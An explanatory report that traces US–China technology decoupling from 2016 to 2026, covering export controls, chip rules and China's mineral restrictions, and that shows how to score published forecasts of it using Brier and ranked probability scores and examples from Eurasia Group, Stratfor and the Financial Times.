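# How well experts forecast US–China technology decoupling after 2016

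## What happened to US–China technology ties, 2016–2026

Decoupling is a deliberate reduction of the links between two economies. For the United States and China, the word mostly refers to technology. Since 2018 the American government has limited sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, and the Chinese government has put limits on minerals that the chip industry needs. Analysts, international officials and users of forecasting websites have published many predictions about how far this would go. Checking those predictions requires a dated record of what the two governments did and attention to what each one meant by "decoupling", because people use the word for several processes that have moved at different speeds.

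Before 2018, American rules let firms throughout the chip supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese government was already trying to rely less on those firms, and in 2014 it had adopted a plan to build a world-leading domestic chip industry by 2030.

### Kinds of decoupling

Trade in ordinary goods is the broadest link between the two countries, and tariffs are the usual tool for cutting it. Chips and chipmaking equipment come under export controls, which forbid selling a product abroad or require a licence to do so. Investment has its own rules. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order to restrict American investment in advanced chips and certain kinds of AI in China, and on 15 November 2024 the Treasury published the rule implementing it.

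Governments have cut research ties much less. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed joint research, open-source technology and the training of Chinese staff among the parts of the chip business open to China. According to a shorter brief by the same agency, American officials refused only three of 482 licence applications to release controlled know-how to Chinese nationals in 2020, the year Washington moved to cut Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, off from foreign chip factories. A 2018 forecast that the two countries would decouple in technology could therefore be right about leading-edge chips and wrong about research.

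Decoupling must also be deliberate. If sales fall because of a slump or because buyers prefer another product, that is not decoupling unless a government set out to cause the fall.

### Why chips, and who makes them

AI systems run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video-game computers. GPUs perform huge numbers of calculations at once, which suits them to both training and running AI models (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). They also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is in short supply. A country that cannot get or make these chips has a hard time building leading AI models.

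No country makes advanced chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, but the most advanced factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. The American share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, according to the Atlantic Council think-tank paper *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. The factories depend on machines from a few suppliers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and several Japanese firms. ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are the best known. The United States does not host most of the production, but nearly every important factory uses American machines and design software, and American policy has relied on this dependence.

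### The three American instruments

The first is the export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses and requires a licence to send many of them to particular countries. How restrictive the requirement is depends on the review policy that goes with it. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse applications by default; under "case-by-case review", they weigh each one. Washington can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods, as it did in January 2026.

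The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Its weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed buying from American firms. The memory-chip maker CXMT, which leads Chinese work on high-bandwidth memory, was still unlisted in September 2025, according to an updated Congressional Research Service report.

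The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Under the version that BIS published on 19 May 2020, a Taiwanese factory needs Washington's permission to deliver a chip to Huawei if American machines etched it, even when nothing in the chip comes from America.

All three rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The new act gave the controls a permanent legal basis. It also lets BIS impose a rule without first publishing a draft for comment, which makes forecasting harder because there is often no public proposal to watch.

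### From ZTE to SMIC, 2018–2020

The first big cut-off, of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE, lasted 89 days. ZTE had admitted 380 violations of American export rules and settled the case in March 2017. A year later it told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it had made false statements about how it had disciplined 39 of the employees involved. On 15 April 2018 BIS issued a denial order, which barred ZTE from receiving American exports. Under a new settlement reached on 8 June, ZTE paid $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, and BIS ended the order on 13 July. These dates come from the BIS *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) presents the settlement as the harshest ever in such a case. The case is hard to use for scoring forecasts because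 the order punished one company's lawbreaking rather than carrying out a policy of separating two industries. It was also so brief that a prediction that Washington would cut ZTE off looked right in May but wrong by August.

The restriction on Huawei, by contrast, stayed in place. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and a year later extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world. It added SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and dozens of other Chinese firms to the list in December 2020 (the month is from *US Restrictions Timeline*, an appendix to a journal article). According to the Atlantic Council, the number of Chinese companies on the list quadrupled in the four years to 2022.

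Up to this point, the controls mostly depended on who the buyer was. A Chinese company that was not on the list could still buy almost any chip Nvidia sold.

### The October 2022 rules and their extensions

New US rules issued on 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They required licences for advanced computing chips and the equipment that makes advanced chips, and they widened the restrictions on foreign factories that produce for Chinese customers. They also barred US citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China. The Atlantic Council reports that hundreds of engineers from American companies left their posts at Chinese chipmakers. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given the reasoning in a speech, saying that the United States had abandoned its old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and now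 wanted as large a lead as possible.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rules on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023), but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish them until 13 October. A forecasting question that closed between those dates could have two defensible answers. The restriction was also partly in place already, which affects any scoring against the October date. In August 2022, officials had told Nvidia, without a public announcement, to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips to Chinese customers.

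Nvidia then built the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second to put them under the threshold. The H800 was legal for about a year, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its AI language model. The second round of rules, published in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023, closed that gap by also counting a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area. Nvidia then built another reduced chip, the H20.

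The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the third round of controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, on 5 December 2024. The rule applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. BIS also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The Dutch and Japanese governments had meanwhile agreed to restrict some of their own equipment exports, but much of the equipment trade stayed legal. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on sales of chipmaking tools to China, the House Select Committee on the CCP complains that suppliers may still sell important machines to all but a few named Chinese buyers. The committee wants tighter rules and so has reason to stress this, but the Congressional Research Service also describes large parts of the trade as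 open.

### Withdrawal, reopening and a new restriction, 2025–2026

On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The United States and 18 partner countries were exempt. Most other countries could import chips up to a ceiling for each company, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It was never applied in the 22 months before a new regulation formally repealed it in November 2026.

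Nvidia's access to China changed repeatedly over the same period. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there. In August the government granted licences in return for 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Both governments therefore contributed to the fall in Nvidia's sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States.

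The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. Chips below two performance ceilings moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Total processing performance, the American regulators' measure of a chip's computing power, must be under 21,000, and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. There are conditions:

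- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The exporter must show that American buyers will not wait longer as a result.

Licence applications for chips more powerful than the H200 still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to sell the H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. The United States has reopened chip sales to China only within these limits.

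Bargaining explains some of the other changes in export controls. In late May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to Chinese customers, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. On 30 September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Six weeks later, after Trump and Xi Jinping had met in South Korea, BIS suspended the rule for a year. There were also no new listings in the first half of 2026, according to *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

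The next restriction concerned chips that never enter China. A Chinese company could use Nvidia's best products over the internet by renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. That equals about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 per chip, a small cluster by the standards of AI training. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,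 Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China, with an exception for American companies operating there.

### China's controls

Chinese restrictions fall mainly on raw materials, where China's position resembles the American one in machinery. In 2024 China banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products. In October 2025 it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, an approach similar to the foreign direct product rule.

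After talks with Washington, Beijing then suspended much of this for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions by two months; AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the extension for rare earths. The April 2025 licences are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the part of the 2024 notice barring exports to American military users is also still in force. In October 2026 China published draft controls on exports of AI technology.

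### How things stand in December 2026

| Date | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2018 | US denial order against ZTE | Ended 13 July 2018 |
| 13 August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act | In force |
| May 2019 | Huawei on the Entity List | Still listed |
| 19 May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei's chips | In force |
| December 2020 | SMIC on the Entity List | Still listed |
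| 7 October 2022 | China-wide controls on advanced chips and equipment | In force, with amendments |
| 25 October 2023 | Wider chip thresholds | In force, easier for some chips since January 2026 |
| 5 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; foreign direct product rule for equipment | In force |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; repealed 19 November 2026 |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
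| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for remote use of chips | In force |
| 2024 | Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Chinese licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
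| October 2026 | Chinese controls on AI technology | Draft |

The Affiliates Rule and the wider Chinese rare-earth controls are both on hold, and will return after 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend the truce again. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

In *No Red Flags*, a newsletter analysis of 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite the restrictions. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were sent, and the figures include ordinary servers, so the ratio is better evidence of goods passing through third countries than of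 how many were AI chips. They also relay reports that, since the November rule, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

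## How to score a published prediction

Scoring predictions fairly against the dated record above requires rules, set before anyone looks up the outcomes, for which predictions count and what counts as right. Suppose an analyst wrote in 2018 that Washington would get tougher on Chinese technology. The analyst was correct about the trend, but almost any later event would have fitted the prediction because it gave no date, policy tool or amount.

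### Which predictions count

A prediction must be published, so that nobody can change its wording afterwards, and it must have a date and a named author, either a person or an organisation. The date shows what the forecaster could have known. Someone who predicted China-wide chip controls in 2019 deserves more credit than someone who predicted them in late September 2022, after Jake Sullivan's speech about keeping as large a lead as possible. An unnamed official in a news story may be testing reactions to an idea, and readers cannot weigh the official's knowledge or motives.

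A prediction can be scored only if some possible event would show that it was wrong. Studies of forecasting discard many predictions that fail this test. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined six years of reports by Canadian government analysts on the Middle East and Africa. About 16% of the forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a probability. Coders could not clearly decide the outcomes of about 20% of the forecasts that did have a probability. The main results excluded both groups. Adding either group back with middling values raised the average error slightly, but it stayed low.

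Excluding vague forecasts can make forecasters look better than they were, since vagueness is one way to avoid being wrong. A better rule is to include any forecast whose direction, at least, can be checked, and to record "cannot be judged" for whatever the author left open. The number of these grades then measures how often forecasters were too vague to grade.

### Grading a forecast made in words

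A forecast about technology controls can be right or wrong about the direction of change, the policy instrument, the size of the effect and the timing. The table grades two invented forecasts from September 2020 about SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker.

| | "Washington will put SMIC and two or three other Chinese firms on the Entity List by the end of 2020" | "China's chipmakers will face growing American pressure" |
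|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right | Right |
| Instrument | Right | Cannot be judged |
| Size | Wrong: officials added dozens of other firms | Cannot be judged |
| Timing | Right: December 2020 | Cannot be judged |

On a simple count of errors the second forecaster wins, with none. The separate grades show that the first forecaster told readers much more.

A prediction can be right on one date and wrong on another because governments reverse themselves, as Washington did over ZTE. If the forecaster named a date, the grader should use it. Otherwise, the grader can say whether the direction was right on a stated day, but should mark the timing "cannot be judged".

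A conditional forecast, of the form "if Washington does X, China will do Y", is graded as an ordinary forecast of Y if X happened. Otherwise, the grade is "cannot be judged". Mandel and Barnes set aside conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgments they collected. That is harder to do in a study of chip controls, because much of the argument is about what controls would lead to.

One way to compare analysts' verbal forecasts with percentage forecasts is to convert the words into numbers. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried this on 14 documents, including forecasts by the private intelligence company Stratfor. One Stratfor forecast gave an Iranian ayatollah a "fair chance" of winning a seat. Readers wrote down the probability they thought each passage implied, and they agreed with each other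 reasonably well. Other people, who had not seen the passages, researched whether the events had happened. These researchers could not reach a conclusion on 50 of the 237 events, and when two of them both gave a verdict, they disagreed 21% of the time.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared intelligence reports with crowd forecasts by having people infer probabilities from the reports. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these probabilities correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. The probabilities may partly reflect the readers' own views, so it is safer to score verbal forecasts by grades and numerical forecasts by formula, and not to rank one group against the other.

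### A precedent from military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed expert predictions similar to the verbal ones on US–China technology. They chose five works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020, one of them a novel, and drew 81 statements about future technologies from them. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Partial credit was allowed, but most grades were 0 or 1, and the mean was 0.76.

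That figure depends heavily on the grading rules. A technology counted as fully achieved if, in any technologically developed country, someone had demonstrated a tested and qualified system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. The grading did not penalize predictions for technologies that arrived early. Kott and Perconti dropped statements they found too vague and removed caveats, so "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will". Some statements were also much easier to get right than others. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" counted as much as a prediction about electromagnetic guns.

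Looser measures gave higher figures. Counting every statement with a grade of at least one half as correct gives 81%, and counting every statement that pointed towards a still-promising line of research gives 89%. Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that used a stricter rule, under which a forecast succeeded only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. Only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead passed. On a 20-year forecast, that rule allows six years either side, so a technology that came ten years early would fail, whereas Kott and Perconti would have given it full marks. The two studies also scored different forecasts, so the rule may not explain the whole gap, but an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its timing rule.

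Kott and Perconti also deliberately left politics out, assessing whether a technology was ready and not whether any government had decided to buy it. Forecasts of decoupling are largely about government decisions, so 0.76 is not a sensible target for them. Their use of several graders and partial credit does carry over, as does their open admission that the study ignored technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

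### Where the numerical forecasts come from

Most crowd forecasts on US–China technology that have a clear resolution come from one website, which has had three names. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, started it as Foretell in June 2020. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) began with broad claims by experts, such as the journalist Orville Schell's remark that a cold war with China was beginning. CSET's staff broke each claim into signs that it was coming true, and then into quantities people could forecast. For rising tension between the two countries, for example, the quantity was the total value of their trade by 31 December 2020.

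In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, which the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran with the software company Cultivate Labs, according to CSET. In 2024 INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, under the American research organisation RAND. RAND (2025) was still promoting it in May 2025 but has since closed it, leaving a read-only archive. RAND counts 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 have scores.

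*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) reports that Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters in October 2020, mostly graduate students in relevant fields, so the crowd was not a panel of China specialists. Each person entered a probability and could update it. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crowd forecast began as a plain average of these probabilities, with a plan to give more weight later to people with good records. The staff had the final say on which answer was correct. The archive's "final crowd forecast" is the last figure before a question closed, when forecasters had the most information.

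### The Brier score

The standard measure of a numerical forecast is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For a set of questions, the score is the average. The 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts averaged 0.074. A forecaster who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240 on the same set.

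Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has an 18% chance expects a score of 0.148 by saying 18%, 0.18 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

SMIC provides a real case. In early September 2020 a Defense Department representative said that the administration was considering adding the company to the Entity List. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) preserves the question that Foretell opened on 16 September, with a deadline of 14 October. The Federal Register was to decide the answer. 85 people took part, the final crowd forecast was 18%, and the listing did not happen in time:

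(0.18 − 0)² = 0.0324, or about 0.03

This is a good score, but the question closed on 15 October, a day after the deadline, so the final forecast dates from when hardly any time remained for a listing. The archive has no earlier crowd figures for this question, so nobody can now check what the crowd thought in September. The score also depends heavily on the deadline. American officials did list SMIC about two months later, yet someone who had said 90% would have scored 0.81 despite being right about the direction and the instrument. The formula penalizes being early as much as being wrong, which is fair for a question with a deadline but makes the score a poor measure of whether the forecaster understood American policy.

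### Questions with ordered answers

Other questions offered several answers. In November 2020, Foretell's users began forecasting the value of American chip exports to China in the first half of 2021, with five dollar ranges as the possible answers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor* (2020) shows that the 62 forecasters put most weight on the middle of the scale, but the actual value fell in the top range. The answer was based on United Nations trade data, so the question covers chips shipped from the United States but not chips that a Taiwanese factory makes for an American company and sends straight to China.

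The grader scores such a question by squaring the gap for each answer and adding the squares. The running totals on the right of the table are for a second measure, the ranked probability score.

| Exports | Crowd | Outcome | Squared gap | Crowd, running total | Outcome, running total | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3.9 billion | 0.09 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.008 |
| $3.9–4.5 billion | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.116 |
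| $4.5–5.1 billion | 0.34 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.462 |
| $5.1–5.7 billion | 0.21 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.792 |
| Over $5.7 billion | 0.11 | 1 | 0.792 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.02 | | | 1.38 |

The crowd's Brier score is 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. Someone with no knowledge who gave each band 20% would have scored 0.80, so the crowd did worse than blind guessing on this question. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the manual for a forecast-scoring program, notes that adding up over answers doubles the score even for a yes-or-no question. The SMIC forecast would score 0.065 on this scale, so averaging 0.03 and 1.02 without converting one of them would be a mistake.

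The Brier score also ignores the order of the answers, so a forecaster who missed by one band gets the same score as one who missed by four. The ranked probability score corrects this by scoring the probability that exports would come in at or below each band's upper limit. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) credits it to Epstein in 1969 and divides the score by one less than the number of answers, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Here that gives the crowd 1.38 ÷ 4 = 0.34, against 0.30 for equal guesses, so the crowd still does worse, but by a smaller margin.

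The ranked score takes the order of the bands into account, and the Brier score does not. If two of the crowd's figures were swapped, so that the bottom band got 34% and the middle one 9%, the Brier score would stay at 1.02, but the ranked score would rise from 0.34 to 0.43 because more of the probability would be far from the actual outcome. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked score for football results. Its use is easier to justify for dollar bands, because $5.6 billion is plainly nearer to $5.8 billion than $4 billion is.

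Neither figure proves that the crowd was bad at forecasting. If its percentages had been exactly right, its Brier score would have averaged about 0.76 over many such questions, barely better than guessing, so the crowd was claiming very little knowledge. An outcome with an 11% chance also happens about one time in nine. Brown (1970) warned in *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems* that it may take many forecasts to tell accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones in politics and military affairs.

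### Beating "nothing will change"

Equal guesses are an easy benchmark to beat. The status-quo benchmark, a forecast that nothing will change, is usually harder to beat over short periods. On the SMIC question, it amounted to a 0% chance of listing and earned a perfect score of 0, slightly better than the crowd's 0.03. The crowd's 18% could still be the better forecast in the long run. The status-quo forecast scores 0.03 better than the crowd's each time nothing happens, but about 0.33 worse each time the event occurs. The crowd's forecast therefore scores better on average if listings like this one happen more than 9% of the time, which is half the probability the crowd gave.

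A forecast of no change becomes easier to beat as the period grows. The American government adds no major new chip control in most months, but a forecaster in 2016 who expected none by 2026 would have missed nearly every American measure in the record.

Forecasts of quantities such as trade can also be compared with an extension of the past trend. Michael Page of CSET did this in March 2021 for 16 Foretell questions whose answers were known. For US–China trade in 2020, the trend pointed to $635 billion and the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, closer to the crowd's forecast. To compare different quantities, Page divided each miss by the width of the trend's 95% confidence interval, the trend model's likely range for the figure. Over all 16 questions, the crowd's average miss was 0.28 and the trend's was 0.54. The crowd was clearly better on nine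 questions and the trend on two, with five ties. Page advised caution because the sample was small and forecasters could see part of the data before some questions closed.

However, the result can depend on the benchmark. Page and colleagues had earlier put US–China trade in 2019 at $560 billion as well, so repeating the previous year's figure would have been right to the nearest $10 billion, while the crowd's forecast was $50 billion too low. The crowd beat the trend forecast but did worse than a forecast of no change. Scoring against only one of these benchmarks would be misleading, and forecasters should have to beat both to get credit for expertise.

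### Selection, hindsight and warnings

People remember and repeat predictions that proved spectacularly right or wrong, so a collection of well-known ones is poor evidence of how experts usually do. It helps to gather predictions by question and date, regardless of outcome. Even then, the sample includes only what authors chose to predict in print. Lehner and colleagues found that their documents mostly left out easy predictions and described things likely to happen, and that even the events that did not occur had an average implied probability of 52%.

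A collection of predictions also cannot show what everybody missed, which Kott and Perconti considered a serious gap in their study. For decoupling, a grader can partly fill this gap by picking an event from the dated list of measures and looking for anyone who forecast it. The August 2025 deal over Nvidia's H20 would be a good one to try.

Graders who know how events turned out may read "fair chance" as a confident forecast if the event happened and as doubt if it did not. Lehner and colleagues tested for this hindsight effect by comparing readings of 11 documents made years after the events with readings of three made beforehand. Hindsight should have made the later readings look more accurate, but they looked less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because one of the three documents read beforehand, a 2011 forecast on Sudan, contained 14 events that readers correctly judged very unlikely.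 The test would be hard to repeat for chip controls because most qualified graders already know the outcomes, but they can at least write down what would make each forecast correct before checking it.

Warnings are the hardest predictions to score. Many people who write about export controls want governments to tighten or drop them, and a forecast of disaster may be an attempt to prevent it. If the attempt works, the forecast looks wrong. Page and colleagues recognized that forecasters on their own platform might similarly enter false probabilities to push policy in their preferred direction, but judged that the platform's benefits outweighed this risk. Brown raised the same conflict of interest in 1970.

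Graders can treat a warning as a conditional forecast. "This will happen unless Washington changes course" can be graded if Washington did not change course. If it did, the grade is "cannot be judged", even when the author later claims credit for the change. If the author left out the "unless", the grader should treat the warning as an unconditional prediction.

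## Whether decoupling would come: analysts' forecasts

Annual forecasts partly solve the selection problem, because anyone who has to publish predictions every January leaves the failures in print beside the successes. Three publishers made annual forecasts about the United States and China and later graded their own work: the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, the private intelligence company Stratfor, and the Financial Times. Their grades need checking against the record, because the graders had often worked on the forecasts.

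### Tariffs and the trade war of 2018

In the Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2018*, the columnist Gideon Rachman predicted that Donald Trump would start a trade war with China. He thought the most likely triggers were two official inquiries, one into Chinese theft of intellectual property and one into subsidised steel and aluminium, and he expected tariffs to follow. He would count the war as started if China imposed tariffs in return or took the United States to the World Trade Organization, a clearer test than most verbal forecasts in this field have. China did both in 2018.

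Stratfor's analysts made nearly the same forecast. According to RANE, the risk-intelligence firm that now owns Stratfor, they expected tariffs on steel and aluminium, further American action after the second inquiry, and an offer of reforms from China that would not prevent the tariffs. They did not expect Washington to answer China's retaliation with further rounds of tariffs. They were right about the direction of policy, the use of tariffs and the year, but underestimated the scale.

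Eurasia Group was further off. In *Top Risks 2018*, the firm's annual ranking of ten risks, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) expected protectionism to grow through subsidies, bailouts and rules favouring local suppliers instead of through tariffs. They also classed the Trump White House as a "red herring", their term for an overrated danger, because they thought a president with a thin Senate majority and a divided party could change very little. They overlooked that existing laws let the White House impose tariffs, and the Commerce Department add firms to the Entity List, without a vote in Congress.

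A year later Bremmer told the Carnegie Council (2019) that the red herring had been "on target". He cited the renegotiated trade deal with Mexico and Canada and the slow American exit from the Paris climate accord as examples of how little Trump had changed. He also said he did not think US–China trade would blow up. In May 2019 Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List.

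### A technology cold war without chip controls

Bremmer and Kupchan did better on technology. Their third-ranked risk for 2018 was a "global tech cold war", and Bremmer and Kupchan (2018), in *Risk 3*, gave it three parts:

- **A race in AI and supercomputing.** They called it close. The United States had the best talent, while China was training more technologists and had more control over its companies.
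- **Rivalry in third countries.** Governments and consumers in Africa, India, Brazil and Europe would choose between American and Chinese cables, cloud storage, phones and security equipment. Security equipment mattered most to them because, like an arms sale, it ties the buyer to the seller for years.
- **A fragmented internet.** China, Russia and others would put up barriers to data and rely less on Western hardware and software, while Washington grew warier of foreign investment in its technology firms.

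The forecast did not mention semiconductors or export controls. It described the two countries drifting apart because each preferred its own suppliers and distrusted the other's, with neither government blocking sales. Three and a half months later, a US order cut ZTE off from American suppliers. A company that planned around this forecast would have been watching European network contracts and Chinese data laws, not preparing to lose its chip supply.

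The next edition, Bremmer and Kupchan (2019), had the same gap. Its *Risk 6* predicted a US–China "technology divorce", in which tariffs would push assembly out of China, visa limits would slow the movement of engineers, and the United States and its friends would shut Chinese equipment out of their 5G networks. Four months later, Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The listing restricted what American firms could sell to Huawei, whereas the forecast was about keeping Chinese equipment out of 5G networks.

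By January 2020 Bremmer and Kupchan had caught up with events. In *Risk 2* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2020), they put chips, cloud computing and 5G at the centre of the dispute and forecast that decoupling would spread to media, entertainment and academic research. In *Risk 3* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2020), they named export controls among the tools that both governments would use. They were right about chips. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in May and blacklisted SMIC in December. There is much less evidence of the wider spread. US–China trade was about as large in 2020 as in 2019, and governments left most joint research alone. In March 2020 Bremmer and Kupchan went further, writing that the pandemic was extending decoupling to manufacturing and services.

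Bremmer and Kupchan also misjudged how far the controls could reach. They expected Taiwan to become more important to China as a source of advanced non-American technology, above all the chips Huawei needed. Four months later, the foreign direct product rule gave Washington a veto over those chips. They had foreseen tougher controls but had apparently assumed that these would cover only American goods.

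Stratfor's forecast for 2020 was shorter and more precise. RANE (2020) recalled that the analysts had expected Washington to "sharpen export controls" on Huawei, and they were right about the instrument, the target and the year. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so they were predicting that an existing dispute would escalate, but a forecast of no change would have missed the rule that tightened the controls in May 2020.

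GZERO Media, Eurasia Group's media company, reviewed the 2020 list in *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020*. The reviewer, who disclosed having worked on the annual reports for 16 years, noted that decoupling was well under way before 2020 and that the pandemic had sharpened the two countries' differences. The reviewer considered Iran the major miss. The review did not check whether decoupling had spread beyond technology, the part of the forecast that was not already obvious in January.

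### Calm relations and new controls, 2022–2026

Eurasia Group's later forecasts mostly concerned the relationship as a whole, and that turned out to be a poor guide to technology policy.

Eurasia Group's *Red Herrings* (2022) rejected talk of a new cold war. It cited China's position as America's largest partner in goods trade, the complicated supply chains binding the two countries, and Wall Street's expansion in China. The analysts granted that the technology sector was fragmenting but thought the two economies were becoming more integrated overall. In GZERO Media's *2022 Top Risks* (2022), Bremmer likewise argued that economic interdependence would matter more that year than nationalism.

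Nine months later Washington issued the October 2022 controls. Goods trade held up and reached a record that year, so the analysts were right about the economy overall but missed the event that mattered most for technology. GZERO Media's *A look back at “Top Risks 2022”* counted the US–China call as correct because hostilities had stayed better contained than some had feared, and did not mention the chip rules. Washington published a second round of chip controls in late 2023, but Bremmer's review of that year, *Hold us accountable*, similarly conceded that Xi's foreign policy had been friendlier than the firm had feared and that Beijing's relations with Washington had been better managed late in the year.

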